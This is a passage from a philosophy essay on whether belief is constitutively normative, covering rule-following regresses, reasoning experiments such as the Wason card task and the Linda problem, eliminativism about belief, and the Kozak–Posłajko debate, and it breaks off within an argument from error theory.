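On a threshold version, Ann can keep her three clashing beliefs and remain a believer, so she can violate the norm of consistency. But the argument from constitution still applies to the threshold itself, because no believer fails to be consistent enough to have beliefs.

Suppose a school removes from its register any pupil who misses more than half the lessons. Then every pupil on the register has attended at least half of them, but it doesn't follow that pupils ought to attend them all. Perhaps they ought to, because lessons are useful or they promised their parents. Similarly, a defender of the threshold version needs a further reason to think that Ann ought to be fully consistent, and a defender of the evaluative reading can appeal to the same reason.

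Wedgwood requires only a disposition to reason well, and Ann can have that disposition and still fail to draw an obvious conclusion when she is tired. Glüer and Wikforss deny that such lapses violate a norm, and García-Carpintero agrees, since the lapses result from things like inattention or excessive complexity. But these causes don't seem to rule out a violation, since a driver who speeds because she is distracted has still broken the speed limit.

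However, an exception to a pattern isn't necessarily a violation. Kettles normally boil water within a few minutes, but a broken kettle doesn't violate anything. Whether Ann's lapse is a violation depends on whether a norm applies to her, and the fact that she usually reasons well doesn't settle that. Wedgwood can say that a norm does apply, because he thinks we can't describe her disposition without mentioning what she ought to believe. His reply to the argument from constitution therefore depends on that claim, and his case for it is incomplete.

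García-Carpintero's own reply is that norms on judging, asserting and inferring cover all acts of those kinds, not only the ones that help to give a term its meaning. Suppose that one must assert something only if it is true. Someone who persistently denied that ordinary circles were circular would probably not mean circular by the word, so we couldn't accuse her of breaking this rule. But someone who understands the word may still assert that a distant field is circular when it is oval. García-Carpintero thinks it is enough that many false assertions like this one violate the norm, even if denying that 2 + 1 equals 3 doesn't count as a violation.

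This is a good answer to the claim that a norm on judgment could never prescribe anything, since a town-wide parking ban is a real ban even though it also covers places where no one could park. But the answer doesn't help the conformity version much. García-Carpintero concedes that a person can't violate the norm in cases where she must conform to have the concept, and in cases where she can violate it, her having the concept doesn't depend on conforming. So he has shown how believers could be *subject* to a general norm of truth, as they are on the subjection version and the consequence view.

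### Fouls, goals and card games

Players can seemingly break a game's constitutive rules, since a hockey player who commits a foul by spearing an opponent is still playing hockey. But a player who shoots wide has only failed to score, and has not broken the rule that putting the puck in the net counts as scoring. The conformity version's requirements are like the scoring rule, so someone who doesn't meet them has failed to believe anything, rather than formed a belief that breaks a norm.

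Anyone who compares irrational beliefs to fouls should therefore say that belief depends on which norms apply, not on whether the believer meets them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Hlobil (2015) for a similar view about language, on which an expression's meaning depends only on the norms governing it, regardless of how people use it. If we extend this view to belief, Ann could break any norm of rationality and still have her belief, so the argument from constitution would not apply.

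But games also require some compliance. If a player in hockey gear sits on the ice doing a crossword and never touches the puck, we would eventually say that he isn't playing, however many rules are in force. It would be just as strange to say that someone has a belief about the shop because certain norms apply to her, if the belief has no influence on anything she thinks or does. A defender of the subjection version can add a condition about influence without making it a norm, but then believing no longer consists *only* in being under norms.

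Games also raise the question of what puts a rule in force. García-Carpintero describes friends who play a card game they all call Rummy, but who one day disagree about whether a player may lay down several winning combinations in one turn or only one. Each answer belongs to a different possible game, and describing either game doesn't oblige anyone to do anything. He calls the rules of a game considered this way weakly normative. They become strongly normative, and give people reasons to act, only if they are in force among the players. We would find out which rules are in force by looking at how the friends are disposed to play and at what they resent, criticize and apologize for.

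The same distinction applies to belief. Even if "belief" meant "state subject to certain norms", something would have to make it true that Ann is subject to those norms. In the card game, the players' expectations and resentments make them subject to the norms. But expecting and resenting are themselves propositional attitudes, so an account of belief in terms of norms can't simply take them for granted.

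### Regress or an idle label

This problem goes back to an objection that W. V. Quine raised in 1935 to the idea that language rests on conventions. People can't have adopted all of these conventions explicitly, because they would have needed a language to do so. But if the conventions are only implicit in how people behave, Quine feared that the word "convention" would become an "idle label" that explains nothing. Glüer and Wikforss raise a similar dilemma for the idea that believing, or having thoughts with content, is a matter of following rules.

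The dilemma depends on the difference between following a rule and merely conforming to it. People who walk down a corridor put one foot in front of the other, but they aren't following a rule that says to do so. A natural explanation of the difference is that someone who follows a rule accepts it, and her acceptance helps to explain what she does. Swindlehurst, in *Blind Rule-Following and the Regress of Motivations*, sets out in detail how this leads to a regress. Suppose that Ann follows the rule of believing only what her evidence supports. On a simple model, her motivation has two parts:

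- She wants to believe what the rule calls for.
- She believes that the rule calls for believing that the shop is open.

The second part is itself a belief. If every belief must come from following a rule, Ann can have this one only if she wants to believe what the rule requires and believes that it requires this belief. That third belief needs a fourth, and so on without end. If having any content depends on following rules, the problem already arises with Ann's desire to comply, because that desire has content too.

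One could avoid the regress by saying that following a rule doesn't require a prior state with content. But then it is hard to say what distinguishes Ann from someone walking down a corridor, and the label "rule-following" explains nothing. *Rules Regresses* treats the regress as an instance of a more general form of argument, and finds the situation slightly more complicated than this dilemma suggests.

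The dilemma would arise even for rules that give useful guidance, so it differs from the complaint that a norm of truth gives none. It is a problem only for those who say that believers *follow* norms. A defender of the conformity version who sees rationality as a pattern in people's thinking can accept that calling the pattern a "rule" adds nothing. Zangwill can agree too, since someone can be under a requirement that she isn't following.

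### Following a rule blindly

The best-known response comes from Wittgenstein, who wrote that he follows a rule "blindly". On one reading, he meant that at the most basic level people follow rules without intending to. Glüer and Wikforss reply that every uncontroversial case of following a rule seems to involve an intention or a similar attitude. In their view, dropping this requirement only for beliefs is an ad hoc attempt to save normativism. Their objection seems fair unless the normativist can explain in some other way how following a rule differs from merely conforming to it.

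Swindlehurst prefers a different reading, which he finds in John McDowell and Alexander Miller, on which following a rule blindly means following it without first *interpreting* it. Someone with the right training sees a signpost and goes the way it points, without needing a second rule about how to read signposts. But she accepts the practice of going by them, which distinguishes her from someone who happens to walk the same way. Swindlehurst thinks belief can work like this. Ann accepts a rule, her training leads her to believe that it applies to the present case, and she needs no further rule to connect the two.

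But the regress arose because Ann needed a belief that the rule applied, not because she needed to interpret the rule. Normativists hold that nothing is a belief unless it comes from following a rule. If training alone produced Ann's belief that the rule applied, then not every belief comes from following a rule. If she formed it by following another rule, we can ask how she came to believe that that rule applied.

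Miller's version is better because it leaves out the further belief. On his view, accepting the rule causes a person to apply it "in the right kind of way", without inference. If accepting a rule is more like having an intention than a belief, a theory of belief can then avoid the regress. But a theory of *content* can't avoid it this way, because accepting a rule still has content. Miller's view also needs an account of what the right kind of way is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that Miller reads Wittgenstein correctly. Wittgenstein explained "interpretation" as replacing one expression of a rule with another, and it isn't obvious why avoiding that should mean avoiding inference.

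Paul Boghossian gives a separate argument that following a rule can't always involve a state like acceptance. Take the rule "answer any email as soon as it arrives". To apply it, I seem to have to infer from the rule and the email's arrival that I should answer it. If inferring is itself following a rule, I need another inference to apply that rule, and so on without end. Glüer and Wikforss respond by questioning whether inference involves following rules. That stops the regress, but a normativist is unlikely to welcome it, because inference is one of the most plausible examples of norm-guided thinking.

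Hlobil proposes instead that the attitude and the activity can be the same thing. On his view, trying to reason correctly is reasoning, so nobody needs an earlier attitude toward the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes raise the worry that someone might try to reason correctly and fail to reason. A very drunk man who stares at a restaurant bill, trying to work out his share, may be an example. Hlobil could say that the man is reasoning extremely badly, but if he only stares, there seems to be no reasoning to assess.

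Steglich-Petersen proposes, more modestly, that a truth norm guides belief if some causal mechanism makes the right difference to which beliefs people form. Glüer and Wikforss answer that such a mechanism could produce the right results in a deviant way that had nothing to do with following a norm. We would also need to say why the bees' dance, which natural selection has shaped, counts as a mere regularity while human thought counts as following a rule. If the answer is only that humans think, we haven't used rules to explain thought.

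### Norms that are in force whether or not anyone follows them

Several recent writers therefore give up the claim that every belief comes from following a rule. Players don't always have the rules of a game in mind, and perhaps believers needn't either, as long as they accept the rules in some general way. But accepting rules still seems to require some states with content. For every belief that Ann forms by following a rule, there would have to be some other state that a rule governs but can't guide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that this result would surprise someone who thinks that belief is essentially governed by rules that can guide it.

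Tracy (2020) replies that normativists only need to claim that norms *ought* to guide belief, not that they do. But if norms ought to guide the formation of every belief, then presumably they can, and the regress suggests that they cannot. The encyclopedia concludes that the view that norms determine content may be viable only if those norms apply independently of what thinkers accept.

The subjection version already includes a similar claim about belief. Its defenders must still explain where the norms get their force, and the comparison with law helps only a little. A law applies to a citizen who has never heard of it, but only because legislators, judges and police officers have many beliefs about laws. Robert Brandom starts from communities, whose members put norms in force by treating one another's performances as correct or incorrect. Since treating something as correct can itself be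 correct or incorrect, Brandom accepts that it is "norms all the way down". Critics suspect another regress, and doubt he can explain how a community creates its first norms.

One could also say that rational norms apply to thinkers without anything putting them in force, as some philosophers believe of moral norms. This position is coherent and avoids the regress. But it makes the subjection version harder to use as an explanation, because we would be explaining something fairly familiar, Ann's belief about the shop, by a norm that itself has no explanation. The consequence view has an advantage here, since on that view Ann is under the norm because she has the belief.

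### Four cards and a bank teller

How rational people are is an empirical question, and psychologists have collected a great deal of evidence on it. In the 1960s Peter Wason devised a task in which people see four cards, showing for example E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether this rule is true: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The right answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would make the rule false. In 1970 Philip Johnson-Laird and Wason reported the combined results of four experiments of this kind. Only 5 of the 128 participants chose correctly. The most common choice was the equivalent of E and 4, which 59 people made, and another 42 chose only the equivalent of E.

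How well people reason with "if" depends heavily on content. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students in Florida to imagine that they were police officers checking the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. The cards stood for a beer drinker, a Coke drinker, a 22-year-old and a 16-year-old. Of 40 students, 29 correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, while none of them solved an abstract version. But the drinking rule concerns what people *must* do, so the students were looking for offenders and not testing whether a claim was true. They may have used a different ability, so the result doesn't establish that everyone can reason with "if" once the letters and numbers are removed.

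In 1994, Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater questioned whether the usual answer is a mistake. Someone who wants to know whether a rare berry makes people ill would sensibly talk to people who have eaten it and people who are ill, rather than question thousands of healthy people on the chance that one had eaten it. Oaksford and Chater showed mathematically that when the things a rule mentions are rare, choosing the equivalents of E and 4 is generally the best way to gain information. Participants' choice is therefore reasonable if they treat the cards as they would treat a question about the world, although the instructions are about four particular cards.

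In 2018 Marco Ragni, Ilire Kola and Johnson-Laird analyzed 228 experiments on the task and found that people were more likely to look for counterexamples with some contents and instructions than with others. People who received feedback on repeated versions of the task also came to choose possible counterexamples more often. This is some evidence that many of them already had the relevant ability, although they could also have learned it from the feedback.

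The conjunction fallacy is a more direct violation of coherence. In a 1983 paper, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda as an outspoken, very bright woman who had studied philosophy and, as a student, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 percent chose it. When another group had to choose which statement to bet on, 56 percent still made the mistake. Tversky and Kahneman also showed some students an argument for each answer, and 65 percent preferred the bad one, which was that Linda is more like an active feminist than like a bank teller.

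Later work shows that the error rate depends heavily on how the question is asked. Klaus Fiedler found in 1988 that errors fell from 91 to 22 percent when he asked how many of 100 people like Linda fit each description. Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer argued that people often take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", in which case their answer may be sensible. Hertwig and Kahneman then tested some of their disagreements together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They reported in 2001 that asking about frequencies did not eliminate the error by itself. It disappeared only when they also removed the irrelevant items from the list and used wordings Hertwig had proposed to make "and" unambiguous.

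People also make the mistake less often when they are paid for correct answers or work together. In a paid experiment by Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin (2010), only about a third of people working alone made it, and about one in ten groups of three did. So the original 85 percent is a poor estimate of how often people would stick to the error after some thought. But a substantial minority made it even with money at stake, and some of them presumably understood the question.

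### How much rationality belief requires

The strictest conformity version would require believers to satisfy every norm of coherence, including those of probability. Most of Tversky and Kahneman's students would then have no opinion about whether Linda is a bank teller. That is hard to accept, particularly since the best explanation of their answers includes their belief that she was very likely a feminist. Evidence that people are irrational in one respect also generally depends on their being competent in many others. Experimenters have to assume, for example, that the participants understood the instructions and remembered what was on the cards.

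Another reason to reject strict versions is that if belief required complete consistency, a person could have beliefs only by luck. In his work on minimal rationality, Christopher Cherniak considers a computer that checks a set of beliefs for consistency by going through every combination of true and false. Even if it checked each combination in the time light takes to cross a proton, checking 138 logically independent beliefs would take more than twenty billion years. Quicker methods often exist, but none that we could expect a person to apply to everything she believes.

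Cherniak's conditions are much weaker. A believer must make some but not necessarily all of the inferences that are apparently appropriate given her beliefs and desires. If inconsistencies arise among her beliefs, she must sometimes eliminate some of those inconsistencies. These conditions are vague, and he doesn't list any inferences that everyone has to make. They fit the experiments easily, because someone who misses the 7 card can usually still make other appropriate inferences, such as those needed to find the exit.

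Davidson thought there are particular requirements that everyone has to meet. *Belief, Rationality and Psychophysical Laws* quotes his claim that nothing a person did could justify us in attributing to her a "straightforwardly and obviously contradictory belief". Yet the logician Graham Priest has argued for decades that some contradictions are true, for example that the sentence "This sentence is untrue" is both true and untrue. He is clear about what he is saying, and it would be perverse to insist that he doesn't believe it. It seems he can believe it because he reasons so carefully about everything else. This favors an overall threshold of rationality over a list of unbreakable rules.

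Glüer and Wikforss argue for a different limit, on how irrational a belief can be if the person holds it for a reason. They discuss someone who believes that vaccines cause autism because his cousin's friend's son developed behavioral problems soon after a vaccination. He is being irrational, but his evidence supports his conclusion very slightly. If it didn't, we couldn't cite it as his reason. But this isn't a limit on belief itself, since on their view a knock on the head can also cause a belief.

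An overall threshold is therefore the most defensible form of the conformity version, and the experiments don't refute it. They count more against Wedgwood's more specific claim that everyone who has the concept "if" has some disposition to use it rationally. He needs only a disposition to make basic inferences such as modus ponens, which the card task doesn't test, and he can explain many other failures by interference. The effects of feedback and incentives fit that explanation. But when people see the correct argument about Linda and prefer the bad one, it is less obvious that anything is interfering with a better disposition, because they may not have had one for this kind of judgment.

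The other three theses don't require believers to reason well, so the experiments don't count against them. But if, as the subjection version implies, no amount of bad reasoning could show that someone isn't under rational norms, then good reasoning can't by itself show that she is. We ordinarily find out what people believe by watching what they say and do, so a defender of the subjection version has to explain why this behavior is evidence of which norms they are under.

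## Which reading protects belief from elimination by brain science

We usually take Ann's beliefs to help cause what she says and does. Eliminativists think brain research might find nothing in her that plays this causal role, and so show that she has no beliefs. Normativists may think their view rules this out, because research on causes can't show that nobody is under a requirement. Whether they are right depends on which of the four theses they hold.

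### The case against folk psychology

The best-known argument for eliminativism has roughly this structure:

1. Folk psychology is a theory that explains what people do by their beliefs, desires and other attitudes.
2. The states that a theory posits exist only if something fits the theory's description of them closely enough.
3. A mature science of the mind and brain may find nothing that fits folk psychology's description of beliefs closely enough.
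4. So science may show that there are no beliefs.

Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argues that folk psychology is a theory by comparing it with physics. Physical laws relate numbers (an object's acceleration equals the force on it divided by its mass), while the rough laws of folk psychology relate propositions. For example, someone who fears that p wants p to be false, and someone who believes that p, and that if p then q, will believe that q unless she is confused or distracted. Churchland thinks "belief" gets its meaning from such laws, as "mass" does from the laws of physics. Stich (1986), in *Leaving belief behind*, also traces the ordinary meaning of "belief" to a commonsense theory. Ann can't refute this view by looking inward. When she reports that she believes the shop is open, she is describing her inner state in the theory's terms,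 and she may be as wrong as the people who once thought they could see the heavens turning around them.

Churchland argues that the theory explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory or how someone catches a fly ball on the run. He adds that it has hardly improved since Sophocles, and that people have had to stop applying it to the wind, the moon and the sea, which they once thought could be angry or jealous. His main objection is that it doesn't fit with physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience. He compares it to alchemy when modern chemistry was taking shape. But he concludes only that we should take the possibility of eliminating it very seriously.

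Some of these complaints are weak. Nobody thinks the theory of tides is false because it doesn't explain earthquakes. Similarly, Ann could still have set off because she believed the shop was open, even if we can't explain sleep by people's beliefs. The poor fit with neuroscience matters more, because it concerns behavior that folk psychology is supposed to explain.

Stephen Stich's 1983 argument was of this more serious kind. As Horgan and Woodward summarize it, current work in cognitive science suggests that we won't be able to identify any state in a mature psychology with a belief, and if so, nobody has beliefs. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich illustrates how this might happen with an example from his 1990 paper with William Ramsey and Joseph Garon. Inspector Clouseau believes that the butler claims to have spent the evening at the village hotel and come back on the morning train.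 He also believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and he infers that the butler is lying. According to common sense, there is a fact about whether the belief about the hotel, the belief about the train, or both led him to this conclusion. But in some artificial neural networks, each piece of stored information is spread over many connections, and each connection helps to store many pieces. If Clouseau's memory works like that, there may be no such fact.

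Andy Clark replies that we can tell which belief caused an action by asking what would have happened without it. If I see a car crash and dial 999, my belief about the crash is a cause because I wouldn't have dialed without it, whereas I would still have dialed if I hadn't believed that cats have fur. Stich answers that this test fails when a person has several beliefs that would each have been enough. Even if Clouseau drew his conclusion only from his belief about the train, he might have drawn it from his belief about the hotel if he hadn't known about the train.

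### How wrong we can be about something that exists

Folk psychology could be wrong about how beliefs work without being wrong that there are any. By 1991 Stich had come to see this as the weak point in the argument for eliminating belief. On a simple account of reference, a theoretical word refers only to things that fit all or almost all of the theory's descriptions. But every theory probably contains some mistakes, so a strict version of this account would imply that almost nothing we believe in exists.

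William Lycan goes to the other extreme. He expects "belief" to refer to some inner state that carries information, even if that state has few of the properties we usually ascribe to beliefs. Stich and his two co-authors had objected that such a lenient account would also let us say that phlogiston exists. Early chemists thought phlogiston was a substance that burning things gave off, and we could say that it is really oxygen and that they were wrong about most of its properties. The three assumed that the right account lay somewhere in between.

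Stich later doubted that there is a right account for such cases. He reports that when people imagine discarding a theory one claim at a time, they often lose any clear sense of whether its words still refer to anything. If he is right, "there are no beliefs" may be neither true nor false, even if folk psychology is badly mistaken. He adds that the answer would hardly matter, since reference is only one of many similar relations between words and things, and stands out only because it happens to match our intuitions.

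For a normativist, however, the answer affects more than which word we use, because if Ann has no beliefs, she can't be required to revise them. So a normativist has to ask whether the states that science does find in Ann are enough to put her under such requirements. Eliminativists need to show that folk psychology is wrong on a large scale and not just in detail. Theories of witchcraft failed on that scale, which gives us reason to ask whether norms would protect belief if folk psychology did too.

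### Folk psychology as a tool for deliberation

Zangwill thinks that eliminativists have misunderstood what folk psychology is for. He argues that if we think of a belief as placing its owner under requirements, then my thought that I have a certain belief bears directly on what I ought to believe, intend or feel. People who reason self-consciously try to meet these requirements by noticing what state they are in, concluding that they should think or do something, and then trying to do it. When Ann notices her three clashing beliefs, she sees that she has to give one of them up. She is describing her mind to decide what to think rather than to explain her behavior.

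Zangwill accepts that we also use folk psychology to predict what other people will do. But a person may not meet the requirements that come with her beliefs, so to predict what she will do, we have to assume that she grasps those requirements and is disposed to comply with them. Prediction therefore depends on people applying folk psychology to themselves.

He imagines people who live alone on desert islands to show that this first-person use is the essential one. They have nobody else to predict or explain, but they still need to apply folk psychology to themselves in order to reason. He finds it hard to imagine people who apply folk psychology only to others, because they would be able to think about other minds but would not reason. He concludes that the scientific evidence is irrelevant, because it bears on how well folk psychology predicts and explains, which is not its main purpose.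 On his view, a case for eliminativism would have to be philosophical, such as an argument that there are no norms of any kind.

The islander needs to reason, but it isn't obvious that she needs the concept of belief to do it. If she sees the tide coming in, she can think, "The tide is coming in, so I should move the boat." Her thought is about the tide, not her belief about it. Zangwill could reply that she needs the concept when something goes wrong. If she is sure she tied up the boat and then finds it gone, she may have to ask which of her beliefs was mistaken. That is plausible, but it makes the first-person use of folk psychology a way of checking one's reasoning, not something all reasoning requires.

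The reverse case also seems imaginable. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, retell a story by Wilfrid Sellars about people who at first can talk only about public objects and events. A genius called Jones then develops a theory that inner episodes, which he models on speech, lead up to their intelligent behavior. They first apply his theory only to one another, then to themselves by observing their own behavior, and eventually they learn to report their thoughts without observing anything. Sellars did not mean this as history, but before his people apply the theory to themselves, they can already reason, sometimes out loud, while using their folk psychology only on others. Zangwill might say that Jones's theory isn't really folk psychology until people use it to decide what to think, but that would assume what the desert islands were supposed to establish.

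A bigger problem is that a practice can depend on false assumptions whatever its purpose. Sailors use charts to steer, not to explain the coastline, but a survey can still show that a charted island doesn't exist. Eliminativists have made a similar reply to others who stress the practical uses of folk psychology. According to Stich and Ravenscroft, eliminativists typically grant that people use it to warn, promise and congratulate, but insist that it is still a causal theory and a seriously mistaken one. Zangwill's deliberator starts from a thought about which state she is in, and that thought is mistaken if nobody is ever in such a state. So his answer succeeds only if science couldn't show that nobody is, and that depends on what it is to be in such a state.

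### What science could fail to find

Zangwill intends his answer to defend both the strong and the weak form of his view. It seems to me that the two forms differ a good deal in how well they withstand the empirical argument, and that the other two theses differ from both in this respect.

The evaluative reading appears to give belief no protection from elimination. People can assess Ann's beliefs only if she has some. If beliefs are states with a functional role, and nothing in Ann has that role, then she has no beliefs for norms of truth and rationality to apply to.

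The best answer for the evaluative reading is that the role may require very little of the brain. Suppose Ann has beliefs as long as she responds to evidence, draws conclusions and acts in suitable ways. We already know that people do these things, and no discovery about neurons could show that they don't. Stich grants that on such an account, which he associates with Daniel Dennett, no discovery about the mechanisms behind behavior could show that people have no beliefs.

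Churchland thinks this sort of defense is far too easy. He imagines an alchemist who responds to modern chemistry by redefining having "the spirit of mercury" as tending to shine, to melt when heated, and so on. Many metals do have those tendencies, so the alchemist could keep his theory. This is a fair warning against redefining a theory to save it, but it applies to belief only if people originally meant something more by "belief" than a set of tendencies.

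Glüer and Wikforss do need something more, because on their view a person's reason for a belief must help explain why she holds it. Suppose Ann concludes that the shop is closed, and either the dark window or the late hour alone would have convinced her. If her memory works like the networks in Stich's example, there may be no fact about which one was her reason. She could still have beliefs if most of the role remained intact. The evaluative reading therefore protects belief to the extent that the role is undemanding, and the norms don't affect how well it does so.

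On the conformity version, Ann needs a disposition to think rationally, and scientists might discover that she lacks it. What looks like a single disposition to reason by modus ponens might turn out to be hundreds of unrelated habits, one for shops, one for trains, and so on. This would be awkward for Wedgwood, who doubts that dispositions a person has together by luck amount to thinking rationally. He could answer that years of learning, rather than luck, have shaped all the habits in the same direction. But then his account depends on a claim about learning that psychologists could test.

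Belief is much safer on Davidson's version. On his view, Ann's beliefs are no more than what a fully informed interpreter could learn, so the details of her brain matter only so far as they affect what the interpreter would conclude. Churchland describes a possible future theory on which any sentence a speaker confidently accepts is like a shadow of a far more complex state in four or five dimensions. He thinks people whose brains worked this way would have no beliefs. Davidson's view implies that they would have many, provided their words and actions made enough sense together.

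Davidson's version protects belief from elimination because the rational pattern it relies on shows up in what people say and do. The pattern would show up even if nobody valued it, so the norm of rationality isn't what protects belief. Churchland gives a good argument against relying on the norm, although he directs it at philosophers who treat folk psychology as a description of an ideal. He says that logical relations between propositions no more make folk psychology normative than arithmetical relations between numbers make the gas laws normative. We happen to value most of the patterns that folk psychology describes, but not all of them. For example, someone who learns that what she wanted with all her heart will never happen is usually shattered, and nobody regards that as an ideal.

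The consequence view ties belief to requirements more closely, but it also gives scientists something to look for. On this view, Ann is under requirements because her state has a certain non-normative nature. If no state has that nature, there are no beliefs and the requirements never arise. Similarly, borrowing money by its nature makes the borrower owe it, but an auditor can still discover that nobody lent Tom anything. Zangwill prefers the weak form because it explains the requirements by the state's nature, but this makes it more vulnerable here, because an eliminativist can deny that any state has that nature.

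A defender of the consequence view might argue in the opposite direction, starting from the claim that we are surer that Ann ought to reconsider than we are of any theory about what beliefs are. If Ann ought to reconsider, and only beliefs could put her under that requirement, then she has beliefs, whatever their nature turns out to be. Zangwill doesn't say what that nature is, which even helps the argument, because scientists can hardly show that nothing has a nature nobody has described.

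This is reasonable to say to someone who already accepts that Ann ought to reconsider. But an eliminativist doesn't accept it, because our only grounds for saying that Ann is under the requirement are the beliefs we attribute to her. Similarly, Tom may feel certain that he owes money, but if the auditor finds no loan, his certainty is not evidence of one. The consequence view therefore protects belief only if we have independent grounds for thinking that people are under the requirements that beliefs would impose.

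The subjection version looks the strongest of the four. If believing just is being under certain requirements, there is no further state that research could fail to find. A brain scan can't show that Ann is free of a rational requirement, just as it can't show that she owes no tax. But defenders of this version still have to explain what puts Ann, and not the shop door, under the requirements that go with believing that the shop is open.

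How well the subjection version protects belief depends on their answer. Zangwill notes that a physicalist who accepted the strong form would say that physical states directly realize rational properties. If those states had to be brain states of some special kind, scientists could find that nobody has them, and the subjection version would be no safer than the others. But the relevant facts might concern what Ann has seen, how she behaves, or how other people treat her. Similarly, tax law applies to people because of where they live and what they earn, regardless of how their memories work. If the relevant facts are of this kind, brain science poses little threat, but only for the same reason it poses little threat to an undemanding functional role.

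The norm does help protect belief in one way. A person can owe tax without being in an internal state that makes her pay. If believing is like owing tax, Clouseau can believe both that the hotel is closed and that the train has stopped running, even if there is no fact about which belief moved him. So a defender of the subjection version can drop the requirement that beliefs be separate causes, on which Stich and his co-authors based their argument.

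She can't appeal to just any norms. Churchland expects people to go on judging how well they think after they have given up talk of beliefs. They might learn to describe their own brain states as readily as we now describe our beliefs, and develop standards for which patterns of activity to encourage. If these standards forbade certain combinations of states, much as consistency forbids certain combinations of beliefs, we could say that the states were beliefs under a new name. But he also imagines a system of communication whose units are neither true nor false and have no relation like entailment to one another. People whose thinking also had that form might be subject to many norms without being subject to the ones that are supposed to make a state a belief.

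The subjection version also makes it harder to see how Ann's belief explains her walk to the shop. Zangwill suggests in a footnote that normative facts may explain what we do when we meet our obligations, as when we hand over five pounds because we owe it. But presumably we hand it over because we *believe* we owe it. If norms affect what people do only through their beliefs about norms, then beliefs seem to be causes.

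### Norms that apply and norms that change minds

The Polish philosophers Piotr Kozak and Krzysztof Posłajko disagreed about this in a 2026 exchange. Posłajko had argued in a 2024 book that beliefs exist but are not real in a stronger sense. In *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, he restates this view and replies to his critics. He accepts that we can truly say Ann believes the shop is open, but he doubts that everyone who shares a belief has something objectively in common that causes what they do. For example, one person who believes that the sea is cold may refuse to swim, while another may plunge in to show how tough she is.

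He compares beliefs to heads of state. Heads of state exist, and diplomats have good reasons to treat them as a group. But some are almost dictators and others mainly attend ceremonies, so there is little to discover about heads of state in general. He thinks the same is true of beliefs. He therefore keeps beliefs, unlike the eliminativists, but agrees with them that we make a serious mistake about our minds by taking beliefs to be inner causes of behavior.

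Kozak, in *Why Should We Be Realists about Beliefs?*, calls this position mild anti-realism and argues that it can't account for the effects of rational norms. He models his argument on one that W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam gave for the existence of mathematical objects. In outline, it runs:

1. We should accept the existence of whatever our best theories can't do without.
2. Our best theories of reasoning imply that norms of rationality influence how people reason.
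3. Norms can do this only through beliefs that cause changes in people's thinking, and whose contents stay the same over time and from one person to another.
4. So beliefs exist, are causes, and have stable contents.

Kozak points out that some people find the right answer even in Wason's card task, and that students can learn logic and apply it, though he doesn't claim that people are very rational. Suppose a student accepts that if p then q and that q is false, and then comes to accept that p is false. Kozak argues that, unless we believe in supernatural gaps in nature, her earlier attitudes must have helped to cause the later one. His argument requires only that beliefs can be rational or irrational, not that they are normative by nature, so a defender of the evaluative reading could use it too.

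Posłajko thinks he can resist the conclusion only by denying that norms of rationality causally influence what people do. He says norms can still be in force in the sense that we can judge people's reasoning by them. On his account, people pick up habits of reasoning through processes that involve no intentions. Others then criticize their reasoning, and further processes of the same kind may improve the habits. He also mentions a puzzle about whether anyone could decide to adopt a logic, since she would apparently need some logic to do so. He doesn't think the puzzle settles the matter, and he admits that it may be a serious drawback to deny that people can intentionally adopt rational norms.

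The argument about gaps in nature doesn't settle it either. The sun and a tree produce a shadow at noon and a longer one at three o'clock. Nothing supernatural happens in between, but the first shadow doesn't cause the second. Similarly, Posłajko accepts that inner states of some kind cause what people do, but doubts that they match the beliefs we attribute. Kozak could answer that many theories treat beliefs as causal roles or patterns of behavior, and that these can have effects of their own, as a badly placed balance point can make a bridge collapse.

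I think sudden corrections are a harder case for Posłajko. Someone working alone on the card task might be about to leave the 7 unturned as irrelevant when she reads a note saying there might be a vowel on the other side. She sees why that matters and turns the card over. Nobody has criticized her, and there has been no time for training. The note's meaning seems to have made the difference, and the obvious explanation is that she came to believe what it said. Posłajko can insist that the inner state responsible doesn't really match that belief. But that state has to respond to the note's meaning, combine with what she already accepts about the rule, and lead to the right action. The better it does all this, the less reason there is to deny that it fits our description of a belief closely enough.

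Posłajko distinguishes norms that are in force from norms that change behavior. This distinction is still useful to a defender of the subjection version, who also needs norms to apply to people whatever causes their behavior. Posłajko also suggests how we might talk about beliefs if we stopped treating them as causes. We could ask what reasons would justify Ann in going to the shop, instead of what made her set off. Zangwill thinks we already do something similar, but Posłajko is proposing a reform. If he is right about what people mean now, the subjection version saves belief partly by changing what we mean by the word.

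Several of Posłajko's critics deny that people who talk about beliefs mean anything as definite as inner causes. His main evidence is that we say "She went because she believed it was open," and the critics reply that "because" need not introduce a cause. One of them, Kalis, cites anthropological work on communities in which people seem to understand one another well without attributing inner causes. Kalis doubts that Westerners attribute them either, except under the influence of philosophy and psychology. Posłajko finds the causal reading simpler, but he agrees that evidence could refute it. If Kalis is right, research that finds no such causes in the brain does not contradict what ordinary people say about beliefs, and beliefs would be safe from the argument for eliminating them even if no norms were part of their nature.

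## Whether denying all norms removes belief as well

If norms protect belief from brain science, that protection depends on norms existing, and some philosophers argue that none do. In *Unbelievable Errors*, Streumer (2017) defends an error theory about all normative judgments, including those about reasons for belief. On this theory, anyone who thinks that Ann ought to reconsider her beliefs about the shop ascribes a normative property to her, and no such properties exist. In *Are there true philosophical theories that we cannot believe?*, an article for Oxford University Press, he points out that lying would then be neither wrong nor permissible, because both are normative properties.

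### From no norms to no beliefs

This theory seems to leave beliefs alone, since it only concerns what people ought to do and think. But together with a constitutive reading it gives a short argument for eliminativism:

1. Nothing is normative, so nobody is under any rational requirement.
2. Necessarily, anyone who has a belief is under some rational requirement.
3. So nobody has any beliefs.

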